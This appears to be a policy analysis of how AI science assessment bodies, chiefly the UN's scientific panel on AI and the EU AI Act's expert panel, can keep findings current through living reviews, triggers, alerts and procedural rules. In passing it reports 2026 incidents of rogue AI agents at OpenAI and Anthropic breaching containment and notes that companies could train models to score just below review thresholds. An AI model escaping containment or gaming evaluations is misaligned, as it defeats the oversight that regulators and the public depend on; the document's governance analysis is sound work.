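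The review teams generally believed that their conclusions still held, but had no easy way to tell readers. One said, "nobody knows what we are thinking". Of the 12 reviews with updates, six reported changed conclusions in their latest version, two reported unchanged ones and four didn't specify. That is a far higher rate than among ordinary Cochrane updates, where eight in 204 changed their conclusions. COVID-19 research was moving faster, but some teams also updated only when they expected a change, which would raise the rate.

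Cochrane did better than most at updating its living reviews. De Silva and colleagues cite a survey of 213 living reviews on all subjects, only 38% of which had been updated, and another of 64 COVID-19 reviews, where the update rate was about half Cochrane's. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* counted 279 publications from 76 living reviews. Half of these publications were partial updates, but the median review had produced only two publications of any kind.

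Many reviews may never have needed the "living" label. In *Compliance with existing standards*, Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues examined 23 Cochrane living reviews and 23 non-Cochrane ones. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three criteria for starting a living review, and none of the non-Cochrane reviews did. The researchers relied on reported information, so some reviews may have met the criteria even if this was not reported. Cochrane reviews still did better in a follow-up sample of ten reviews from 2025 and early 2026.

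Some teams have found ways to inform readers without republishing the whole review. An *Annals of Internal Medicine* review of masks published short alerts when its conclusions were unchanged and a major update when they changed. Cochrane's review of electronic cigarettes lists the new studies from each monthly search in its version history before adding them to the analysis. A review of the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid kept a public spreadsheet of what its team had found since publication.

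### Can AI tools do the searching and screening?

Several authors told De Silva and colleagues that automation was the key to reducing the workload. Elliott and colleagues were already hopeful in 2014, when experiments suggested that machine learning could cut manual screening of titles and abstracts by up to half in new reviews and by more than 90% in updates.

*Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* collects results from later tools, including large language models. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified every study that the human reviewers eventually included and would have cut their screening work by 65% to 85%, but it might not do as well on another subject. With LitQuest, a screening platform, people still had to read 36% of the records on average. The reported savings are based on LitQuest finding 95% of relevant studies, so it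 could miss one in 20.

Extracting data from papers is harder. When two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, extracted the same data separately, they agreed on 87% of items and were right about 94% of those. They therefore agreed on a wrong answer for about 5% of all items, which a reviewer who checked only disagreements would miss. Where the models disagreed, each then criticised the other's answers, which raised accuracy to 76%.

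All these models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the same overview reports that reviewers rarely use automation to publish updates, the stage at which Cochrane's reviews stalled. A faster search would have done little to speed up the publication of a manuscript that spent half a year in peer review.

Evidence on AI is also harder to search than evidence in medicine, where reviewers can use indexed databases and registries that list trials before they finish. Much of the evidence on AI appears in system cards, company posts and preprints, and a company can revise or remove its web pages. An assessment body would have to build its own register of sources and archive them. It should also be wary of letting a company's model screen studies of that company's products. It could reduce this problem by using models from competing developers and having people check a random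 sample of the rejected studies.

### The case for rolling review of AI evidence

Many questions about AI meet Cochrane's criteria for a continuously updated review better than most medical questions do. Governments are making decisions about AI agents, cyberattacks and biological misuse now, the evidence is uncertain, and new models regularly overturn earlier findings. If a body searched for new evidence every month and revised its review within another month, the review would never be more than two months out of date. A measure that doubled every four months would grow only 1.4-fold in that time.

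Continuous updating helps most when a body applies it to individual findings. Findings on capabilities go out of date much faster than findings on employment, but a fixed report updates both on the same schedule. In a continuously updated review, the body can leave the finding on employment unchanged and post the date it last looked for new evidence. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report has no such dates.

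METR's page on time horizons already works partly this way. METR adds new models to a single chart, and it posted its warning about unreliable measurements on the same page. But METR reports its own measurements, which is much simpler than weighing other people's studies and getting experts to agree on the wording.

Workload is the most serious objection to continuous updating, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. An assessment covering hundreds of findings could not update them all continuously, but it could probably manage 20. Processing the searches for 20 findings would take 120 hours a month, less than one full-time job, at the upper figure of six hours per question from Cochrane's pilots. Screening, analysis and review would take additional time, and the AI literature may be harder to process. Still, a small paid staff and reviewers with reserved time would avoid the reliance on volunteers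 and spare hours that caused many COVID-19 teams to fail. A body without the money for this would do better to publish an annual report on time.

Officials also need a fixed text to cite. If a ministry cites a finding in a draft law in March, the wording at that web address may have changed by June. Elliott and colleagues recommend citing the version number and the date of access, which works if the body keeps every version online permanently. The body could also freeze one edition a year for negotiations, so that all delegates use the same text.

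A protocol is a fairly good defence against the risk that a body which revises constantly will end up following the news. Each month, the authors search for evidence on every listed finding, including those no journalist is writing about, and publish the result even when it is "no change". This is more systematic than choosing the subject of each brief as events unfold. Some bias remains, because someone still chooses the list, and companies decide which results to release and when.

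Frequent small edits can hide a large change. An assessment might move from "unlikely" to "possible" to "likely" over successive revisions, none of which attracts attention. A change log would expose this drift if it compared each version with the frozen annual edition as well as the previous version. Akl and colleagues' checklist covers most of what such a log needs, but authors have to fill it in. A third of the updated COVID-19 reviews did not indicate whether their conclusions had changed, so editors should be able to reject unexplained revisions.

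Even a well-maintained review can go unread. One COVID-19 review author said that not all national policymakers knew about her team's work, and that people treated it as "just another study". Golob and colleagues examined 46 living reviews and found that clinical guidelines had cited only ten. Another author told De Silva and colleagues that the reviews were used most in her own country, where the team had ties to the national COVID-19 guidelines. Cochrane advises authors to look for a partner like the guideline group before they start. For AI, that would mean finding an agency that has agreed to reconsider a specific rule or safeguard when a specific finding changes.

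## What should trigger a new assessment, and who watches for it?

If an agency promises to reconsider a rule when a scientific finding changes, someone has to notice the change. An assessment body can start a review on a set date, after an incident, when a measurement crosses a threshold, or at the request of someone entitled to ask for one. Each kind of trigger misses different developments, so the choice affects both what governments hear about and how soon.

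### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed date is the hardest trigger to suppress, because the review goes ahead whether or not anyone thinks something important has happened. But AI companies don't follow the same calendar. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. They could not agree on how often to update such estimates, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates, rather than fixed schedules alone. With only a calendar, experts update too rarely when AI is changing fast and waste effort when little has changed.

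An incident provides evidence from real conditions, which tests can't fully reproduce. But it can trigger an assessment only after something has gone wrong and somebody has reported it. A slow decline in the hiring of young workers produces no incident. Relying on incidents also draws attention to spectacular events, which was one of Tucker and colleagues' complaints about the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack.

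A measured threshold can give warning before harm occurs, but only about things that people measure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. That total does not capture capability gains from extra computing after training. The Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

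A request can prompt a review that no date, incident or measurement would have triggered, and it means at least one reader will be interested in the result. But the people entitled to ask may prefer not to know the answer. A government that hopes one of its companies will lead the world market has little reason to request a review of that company's failures. And experts tend to ask about the risks they already study.

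### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act gives experts a legal way to request an assessment. A scientific panel can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The panel advises enforcers, so its role is narrower than the UN Panel's.

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel has 60 members, the legal maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. The Commission says most work in academia and the rest in public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The published list includes at least one national of every EU member state and 11 people from outside the EU, Norway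 and Iceland, among them Yoshua Bengio.

The EU AI Act's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the panel's reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than the one normally used for findings in a scientific assessment, but it suits a warning meant to start an investigation.

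The procedure is in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which requires more support for each successive step:

| Step | Support needed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | Members acting on their own initiative | Nobody |
| Hold a hearing with outside groups | Three members | The chair |
| Request documents from a company | One third of members, or 20 of 60 | The AI Office |
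| Issue the alert | A simple majority of members, or 31 of 60 | Nobody |
| Act on the alert | A decision by the AI Office | The AI Office |

A proposal needs a majority of all members, so in an ordinary vote an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The panel's rules may also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. This would make it much easier to reach 31.

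After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It can request information from the company, have the model evaluated and request corrective measures. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, made up of member state representatives. The panel's secretariat then appoints three members to advise on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to act, it must close the alert. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, which requires the company to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

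The decision can take longer than the two-week limit suggests, because the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies that information. The panel has no deadline for preparing an alert.

Two other rules may discourage members from starting an alert. The European Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members are not paid for alerts they start themselves. And only a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, can ask for company documents. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the secretariat that appoints the rapporteur, so members who suspected that the AI Office was neglecting a risk would need its cooperation to see a company's files. They could still issue an alert based on public evidence.

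### No known alert so far

The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention no qualified alert, but the panel may still have issued one. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but doesn't list alerts among these documents.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 suggest why the panel may not have needed one. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the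 requests concerned model safety and security, but the Commission did not name the companies that received them.

The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, 18 days after the UN Panel published its brief on the subject. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result.

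So the panel influenced an investigation without issuing an alert. An alert would matter more if officials had not heard of a risk or did not want to investigate it, but nobody has yet seen the procedure work in such a case.

### What critics wanted changed

The first draft of the regulation required a qualified majority, a larger share of members than a simple majority, for an alert. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (November 2024). It argued that an alert only informs the Commission and doesn't automatically lead to designation, so a high threshold could delay or block useful evidence for little benefit. The final text requires a simple majority.

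The Future of Life Institute had less success with its proposals on openness. It wanted the secretariat to publish alerts without naming the company or model, and the AI Office to publish a summary of each decision on whether to act. The final regulation requires neither. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since an alert may rest on a mistaken suspicion or describe a weakness that attackers could use. With so few companies at the frontier, readers might also guess which one an anonymous alert was about. But these reasons apply less to the AI Office's decisions. The Office could publish how many alerts it had received and how many it had closed without revealing anything sensitive, and outsiders could then tell whether it was ignoring the panel.

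Another criticism came after the regulation was adopted but before the Commission had chosen the panel's members. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to accept national quotas. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or associated European countries, and every member state gets a seat if it has a qualified applicant. Zenner doubted that very small countries could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had supported a seat for every country because it would give fair representation and still leave room for outside experts.

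Nationality is a poor guide to whether members have enough expertise, but the quotas could still cause problems when combined with the voting rule. If five members understood a new biological risk well, they would have to persuade 26 others who might know little about it. A short internal review by specialists before the vote would help, and the panel is free to add one to its procedures.

### Who measures AI between assessments?

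An expert panel can respond only to what reaches it. Several organisations measure AI, or record its failures, often enough to supply an assessment body with signals:

| Source | What it measures | When it publishes | Access it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | At irregular intervals | Companies' voluntary cooperation, for unreleased models |
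| METR | How long and difficult a task AI agents can complete | When it has tested new models | Companies, for unreleased models and internal data |
| Epoch AI | Benchmark scores, computing power and other trends | Frequently, as new data appear | Mostly public models and information |
| Incident databases | Reported failures and misuse | As reports arrive | News coverage and voluntary reports |
| International network of AI institutes | Whether institutes in different countries get comparable test results | After occasional joint exercises | Whatever access its members have |

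The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that can study subjects too sensitive for most researchers. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a complete attack. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants welcomed such open-ended tests for being closer to real conditions than ordinary benchmarks. An assessment body could commit to reviewing its findings on cyberattacks whenever models improve markedly on a cyber range. But if the institute could not publish the details, the assessment body would have to rely on the institute's account.

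METR's time-horizon chart offers a long data series, but a threshold based on it would stop working once models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Epoch AI depends less on companies' permission, so outsiders can check its figures more easily, but it gets access to most models only after release. An assessment body that used both could compare early information from inside companies with later public evidence.

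Incident databases include failures that no tester thought to look for. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, sorts reported incidents by risk type and harm. Workshop participants warned that reports are selective and often don't record which AI tools were involved or what they did. Registers of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's part in an attack even when other sources have confirmed it. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. It is therefore better to use a database to find individual cases worth investigating than to trigger an assessment whenever the total passes a threshold.

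If one institute's result is in doubt, the network of AI institutes could have another country's testers try to repeat it. The network is less suited to giving the first warning, because joint exercises take time to organise and its members depend on the same few companies for access.

The EU also has channels that don't depend on companies volunteering information. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Firms that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect that company of breaking the rules. The general complaints tool is less useful here because it isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the obligations specific to general-purpose model providers. At the end of July, KIRO 7's *EU to crack down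 on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies.

### Turning incident and usage data into triggers

Collecting signals is easier than deciding which findings they affect. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a record of the assumptions behind each risk estimate, the evidence for them, and how confident the experts are in each one. The people maintaining the estimate can then check new information against the record.

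Suppose an estimate of the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks assumes that only skilled attackers can complete a certain step. A company then finds in its usage logs that several novices have completed it with a model's help. The assumption has failed, so the experts must review the estimate, even if the attacks did so little damage that a rule based only on damage would not have triggered a review.

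Workshop participants thought the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a core assumption could each justify updating an assessment. They suggested that some institution should collect information, possibly from threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how people use AI models through companies' APIs, and turn it into triggers for review.

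The workshop outlined this role but did not design the institution or settle who would have access to the logs, how large a change would count, or who would pay. Participants were also concerned that existing work on risk models and AI testing had too few resources to keep up. The discussion was about numerical models of misuse and loss of control, but a scientific assessment also covers subjects such as employment and education, where experts may find it harder to reduce a finding to a list of assumptions.

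The idea could still work for an assessment's most important findings. If a report concludes that current safeguards prevent most misuse, it could list the three or four facts that conclusion depends on. Anyone who later saw one of those facts change would know which finding to question. One of Jackson's co-authors, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, sits on the EU panel, which could try this approach in its work on cyber risk and loss of control.

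### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

No screen will pass only the signals that matter. Suppose an assessment body receives 40 signals a year, and four of them would change a finding if the body investigated. A loose screen that catches 90% of those four and wrongly passes 20% of the other 36 would pass about 11 signals a year on average, and about seven of them would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, but false alarms commonly outnumber the signals that matter when important signals are rare.

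On average, the screen flags about 11 signals a year, of which 3.6 matter and 7.2 don't. Although it catches nine in ten of the signals that matter, two-thirds of the signals it flags are false alarms. If a small team takes three weeks to review each flagged signal, it spends 32 weeks a year on reviews, about 22 of them on false alarms.

A stricter screen might pass only 5% of the unimportant signals but catch only 70% of the important ones. The body could instead keep the loose screen and add a half-week check by a specialist before each full review. In the table, that check passes 95% of the important signals that reach it and 10% of the others.

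| Method | Full reviews a year | Reviews that matter | Important signals missed | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose screen | 10.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Strict screen | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 14 |
| Loose screen, then short check | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 18 |

The strict screen takes less than half the work of the loose one but misses three times as many important signals, or more than one a year instead of one every two and a half years. It avoids 6.2 reviews a year and misses 0.8 more important signals, so the loose screen is worth the extra work if catching one more important signal justifies about eight extra reviews. That is plausible for evidence that agents can escape their controls but much less so for a new record on a mathematics benchmark, so a body may reasonably use different screens for different subjects.

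The short check gets most of the benefit of both screens, provided the specialist doesn't make the same mistakes as the first screen. The EU's rules follow a similar logic. Issuing an alert takes a majority of the panel (31 members), but a third of the panel (20 members) can request company documents, so they can ask for more evidence before the majority has to decide.

In practice, a body won't know how many important signals it has missed. Checking a few rejected signals at random would reveal little, since only about one in 70 of those rejected by the loose screen matters. It would learn more by checking each year whether it had rejected earlier signals about findings that have since changed.

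### Who should be able to start a review?

It should be easier to start a review than to publish a warning, because a mistaken warning can harm a company or cause governments to take later warnings less seriously, while a mistaken review wastes a few weeks of work. A minority of experts should be able to open a review, but a majority should have to approve its findings. The EU panel comes close to this. Its members can begin preparing an alert by themselves, although the rules on pay and documents make it harder to finish one.

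Governments also need a way to request an assessment. In the EU, national authorities that supervise AI products can request the panel's help, and the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. An international body would have more reason to worry about governments requesting reviews of rival countries' companies. It could require support from several governments in different regions, or let any government make a request and leave the decision to the experts. The second option is faster, and one government's request would still be a sign that an assessment may be needed.

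Letting several groups request a new assessment protects against one of them ignoring a problem, but only if they would notice different things. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU panel. He can carry information quickly between them, and he has only one of the 60 votes on the EU panel. But three bodies that share members and read the same test results are less independent than they appear. A request from a labour ministry or a consumer organisation might add more than a request from another group of AI safety researchers.

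### How publishers of signals can steer attention

AI companies control much of the evidence, and the Commission first learned of the 2026 incidents from the companies. Early notice is valuable, but it lets a company describe an incident before anyone else has examined it.

Companies can have reasons to draw attention to risks as well as to play them down. Jackson and colleagues describe strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to make risks look small, and workshop participants worried that developers report successes and leave out failures. But a company may also publicise a dangerous capability to show how powerful its model is, or because strict rules would burden smaller competitors more. An assessment body therefore can't correct for company bias by assuming that every risk is larger than reported.

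If a certain score triggers a review, a company can also manipulate the process by not running that test, or by training its model to score just below the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would prevent this, but then the public couldn't check whether the body had followed its own rule. A better defence is to publish the threshold and let independent testers choose some of the tasks shortly before each test. The workshop also warned against letting the same organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it.

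Too many signals can also delay the review of important ones. If companies, campaigners and journalists together raised the number of signals from 40 to 100 a year but still only four mattered, the loose screen in the example would flag about 23. Only one in six of those would matter, and reviewing all of them at three weeks each would take a single team about 68 weeks. An important report could go out of date in the queue even if nobody tried to suppress it.

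Requiring companies to provide information is a partial remedy. Mondaq notes that a company can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to some formal requests, whereas it can choose what to include in a voluntary briefing. But officials must know enough to ask the right questions, and experts and whistleblowers can help with that.

Participants in the workshop proposed a neutral organisation, neither governmental nor commercial, to which companies could report problems. They modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Participants also suggested legally protecting people who disclose a risk in good faith before a fix is ready. This would bring in more reports of near misses, but lawmakers would have to ensure that a company could not escape liability for negligence simply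 by reporting it.

An assessment body can make steering easier to detect by keeping a public log of the signals it receives, who sent them and why it did or didn't act, with sensitive details removed. Readers could then see if most of its reviews began with company announcements. The log would also show which subjects the body had received no signals about, so it could look for evidence itself.

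## What rules does a standing review body need?

A body that publishes every few months has little time to argue about procedure between deadlines, so it has to settle in advance who chooses the subjects, who writes, what counts as evidence and what happens when members disagree. The main bodies have answered these questions very differently.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | EU scientific panel |
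|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Member governments | UK government | The Panel itself | The panel, if its secretariat agrees |
| Agenda | Governments approve each outline | The chair decides | The Panel chooses within a broad mandate | AI Office requests tasks; members can start alerts |
| People | Governments nominate authors; leading scientists select them for one report | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | General Assembly appoints 40 members for three years | Commission appoints up to 60 members for two years, renewable |
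| Evidence | Published research up to a cut-off date | "High-quality" sources, peer-reviewed or not | Existing research; no known published test | Public evidence, plus company documents on request |
| Checks on drafts | Experts and governments comment; authors reply in writing | Advisers comment | No UN approval; no known published procedure | A rapporteur leads each task; members vote |
| Disagreement | Consensus | The chair decides; advisers can record dissent | "Broad consensus" | Simple majority |
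| Members' interests | Confidential, but a committee reviews them | Reports should be open about them | Members must disclose them; no known public declarations | Public declarations |
| Money | Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments | UK government commissioned the first report | Three governments and a private fund | European Commission |

The Safety Report's rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The government wrote them for the first report and planned to review them before any later one, so the 2026 edition may have followed a revised version.

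### Who sets the agenda?

Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report years before publication, which leaves time to object if something is missing. A body that issues briefs picks subjects several times a year at short notice. Each choice gets less scrutiny, yet it matters more because a brief covers only one subject.

Under the UK government's rules, Bengio has the final say on scope, with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. This is fast, and readers know who is responsible, but the scope depends heavily on one person's sense of what matters.

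The UN Panel chooses its own subjects. In July, the United Nations report named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs. The first two briefs were about loss of control and capacity-building instead. The list was open-ended, and the OpenAI incident was a good reason to depart from it, but no such event prompted the second brief. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, China urged it to make capacity-building a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Capacity-building matters to developing countries generally, so this doesn't show that China influenced the choice. But the suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the Panel had published its reasons.

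Tucker and colleagues raised a similar problem in July. They thought the Preliminary Report gave the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the Panel's best-known members study. They complained that readers couldn't tell whether the Panel had judged these subjects most important or had followed its members' interests, though they did not question those members' integrity. A short published note on why the Panel chose a subject and which others it turned down would help and take very little time.

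### Who appoints the members, and for how long?

The UN's open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, so the General Assembly had no extra candidates to choose from. No more than two members may share a nationality.

IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that all 40 members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Unless many members return, the Panel will lose most of its experience at once. The IPCC can absorb a change of authors because a new team has years to learn the work, but a panel that must be ready to write a brief at any time has no quiet period for a handover.

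Frequent publication also limits who can serve. To produce their first report, the Panel's members held a three-day meeting in person and over 60 virtual meetings in about three months, or nearly five a week. Few members would have attended them all, but the workload still favours experts whose employers give them time off. Large companies may be able to do that more easily than small universities.

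### Which evidence counts?

The more recent the evidence, the more of it consists of company announcements and preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. A body that accepted only peer-reviewed work would miss the newest models, so the UK government's rules allow other sources if they are "high-quality". The rules do not define the term, which leaves Bengio and his writers to judge each source under time pressure.

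The UN Panel cites clinical trials in *The Lancet*, many preprints, and posts by companies including Anthropic, Google and Yandex. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. One of their examples, the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete, is debatable because the estimate comes from METR, which is not a developer, though it relies on developers for access.

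Panel members also wrote some of the papers the Panel cites. Bengio's International AI Safety Report appears twice in the reference list, under different numbers. A panel of leading researchers can hardly avoid citing its own members, but it could have someone else judge each member's work. This is harder to organise when a brief is due in a few weeks and only two or three members know the subject well.

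Confidential material makes a review body's findings harder to check. The EU panel can seek company documents through the AI Office, but its members must keep what they learn confidential. The panel can therefore check claims that outsiders cannot, but outsiders have to trust its findings. A reasonable rule would require at least two members without ties to the company to read the material, and would require the panel to tell readers whenever a finding depends on confidential material.

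### Who checks the drafts?

The UK government's rules require the Expert Advisory Panel to meet at least twice for each report. Its members comment on drafts, and the secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the changes. By July 2025, the panel advising Bengio included representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Collecting comments from that many people is practical for an annual report but difficult for an update due in two or three weeks.

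The UN Panel may consult outside experts informally. In July it called its report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests it expected most outside comment to come after publication. That is defensible for a preliminary report, as long as the Panel later revises the text in response. Publishing a brief this way is riskier because governments may act on it within days.

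Rapid publication also makes qualified reviewers harder to find. The people best able to check a brief on AI agents are often busy studying the incident it covers, and some work for the company involved.

### What happens when members disagree?

If Bengio's advisers can't reach a consensus, he decides. Advisers who still disagree after seeing a near-final version may have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's rules give this option only to the advisers, most of them government nominees, and don't mention the scientists who write the report.

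The UN Panel describes its July report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore know that some members disagreed, but not who or about what. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want the Panel to set out competing views with the reasons for each, and to publish its threshold for consensus.

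When a deadline is close, the easiest way to deal with a disputed sentence is to make it vaguer or delete it. A footnote recording the objection takes less time than further negotiation and gives readers more information. The footnote should include a reason, because otherwise a member could cast doubt on a finding without defending the objection.

### How does a body correct its errors?

The IPCC adopted a formal procedure for handling possible errors in 2011, after criticism of its 2007 claim about Himalayan glaciers. The UK government's 2024 rules for the Safety Report include no such procedure. Neither Bengio's daggers, which were added before publication, nor the UN Panel's list of versions replaces one.

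Errors also spread faster when a body publishes often. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will probably draw on the briefs when they write the next annual report, so a mistake in a brief could reappear there, with the brief as its source. A correction rule should require the body to answer an error report by a set date and to check every later document that used the mistaken finding.

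### Who pays, and who staffs the secretariat?

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or in-kind support for the UN Panel's first report. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel has not published the amounts or any conditions, though they don't claim that the donors influenced the report. Irregular donations suit a single report better than continuous monitoring of the evidence, because staff need salaries between publications. If a donor withdrew halfway through the year, the Panel might have to stop issuing briefs.

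The secretariat also affects the Panel's independence. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for money and authority over AI, so governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. Governments were also unwilling to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy role. That office nonetheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies.

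The United Nations report lists three people who helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration, which is a sensible separation. The report mentions no similar arrangement for its nine rapporteurs, who came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office. Part-time members are more likely to depend on a first draft from full-time staff when they have less time. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the secretariat and the scientific work, and pooled funding so that no government's money is tied to a particular publication.

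### A panel that writes its own rules

In the IPCC and the equivalent body for biodiversity, an assembly of all member governments sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke, who represented developing countries in the UN negotiations, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel and settled for a vague resolution. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore work out the rules and then apply them.

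The EU panel has less freedom to set its own rules. Its members adopt them by simple majority, but the secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them, according to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). The rules must cover subjects such as voting, and the panel must review them at least every two years. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, so it has some control over the rules of a panel that may need to criticise the Office for inaction.

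The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have published its rules of procedure, its members' declarations of interest or a review procedure for briefs. At the start of July 2026, it had web pages for its report, members, timeline and resources, but none specifically for its rules. The Panel may have adopted rules without publishing them, or may still be writing them. In October, Tucker and colleagues listed the Panel's "structural opacity" as one of four main concerns about the first brief.

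Writing its own rules has advantages for the Panel. Governments could have used detailed rules to interfere in its work, and the Panel can now change a procedure that turns out to be too slow for AI. But the Panel's members also decide how strictly to police their own conflicts of interest. If they published the rules, outsiders could at least check whether the Panel followed them.

### Who can see members' interests?

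Tucker and colleagues compare how three other bodies handle members' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual members' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

UN Panel members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. As UN experts on mission, they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The FAQ does not explain who reads the disclosures or when a member must step aside.

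The European Medicines Agency's approach looks the most practical for a body that writes briefs. Staff could search the database for ties to a company on the day somebody proposes a brief about it. Disclosure before each meeting, as at the World Health Organization, brings out interests specific to the subject but adds a step to every brief. A confidential review could also be quick if the committee were always available, but readers would have to trust its judgement.

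Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. A brief about OpenAI could help or harm a competitor, an investor or a supplier. Even if no member let such an interest affect the text, readers would want to know whether anyone who worked on it had one.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but readers can't easily judge how serious the ties are without itemised declarations.

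Disclosures can be brief. Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, states below their July article that she belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. The article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors.

Someone must also act on what members disclose. The EU has experts publish their declarations and also requires the AI Office to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. The UN Environment Programme's draft conflict-of-interest policy for another science panel covers everything the panel produces, from full assessments to quick scans for emerging issues. The same scope would suit the AI Panel, because a short brief about one company can create a more serious conflict than a long report about the whole field.

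### Two proposals from 2025

Before the General Assembly settled the Panel's design, two groups of researchers proposed more detailed designs. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall tried to combine independent science with enough government involvement to make countries take the results seriously. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues wrote *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (2025) for the AI Policy Lab, where several of the Panel's later critics work.

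| | Morse and colleagues | AI Policy Lab | What the UN adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A committee of 15–20 and four working groups of 15–20 | 35–50 | 40 |
| Terms | Two years, renewable for the committee | Replace a quarter or half of members every 2–4 years | Three years, all ending on one day |
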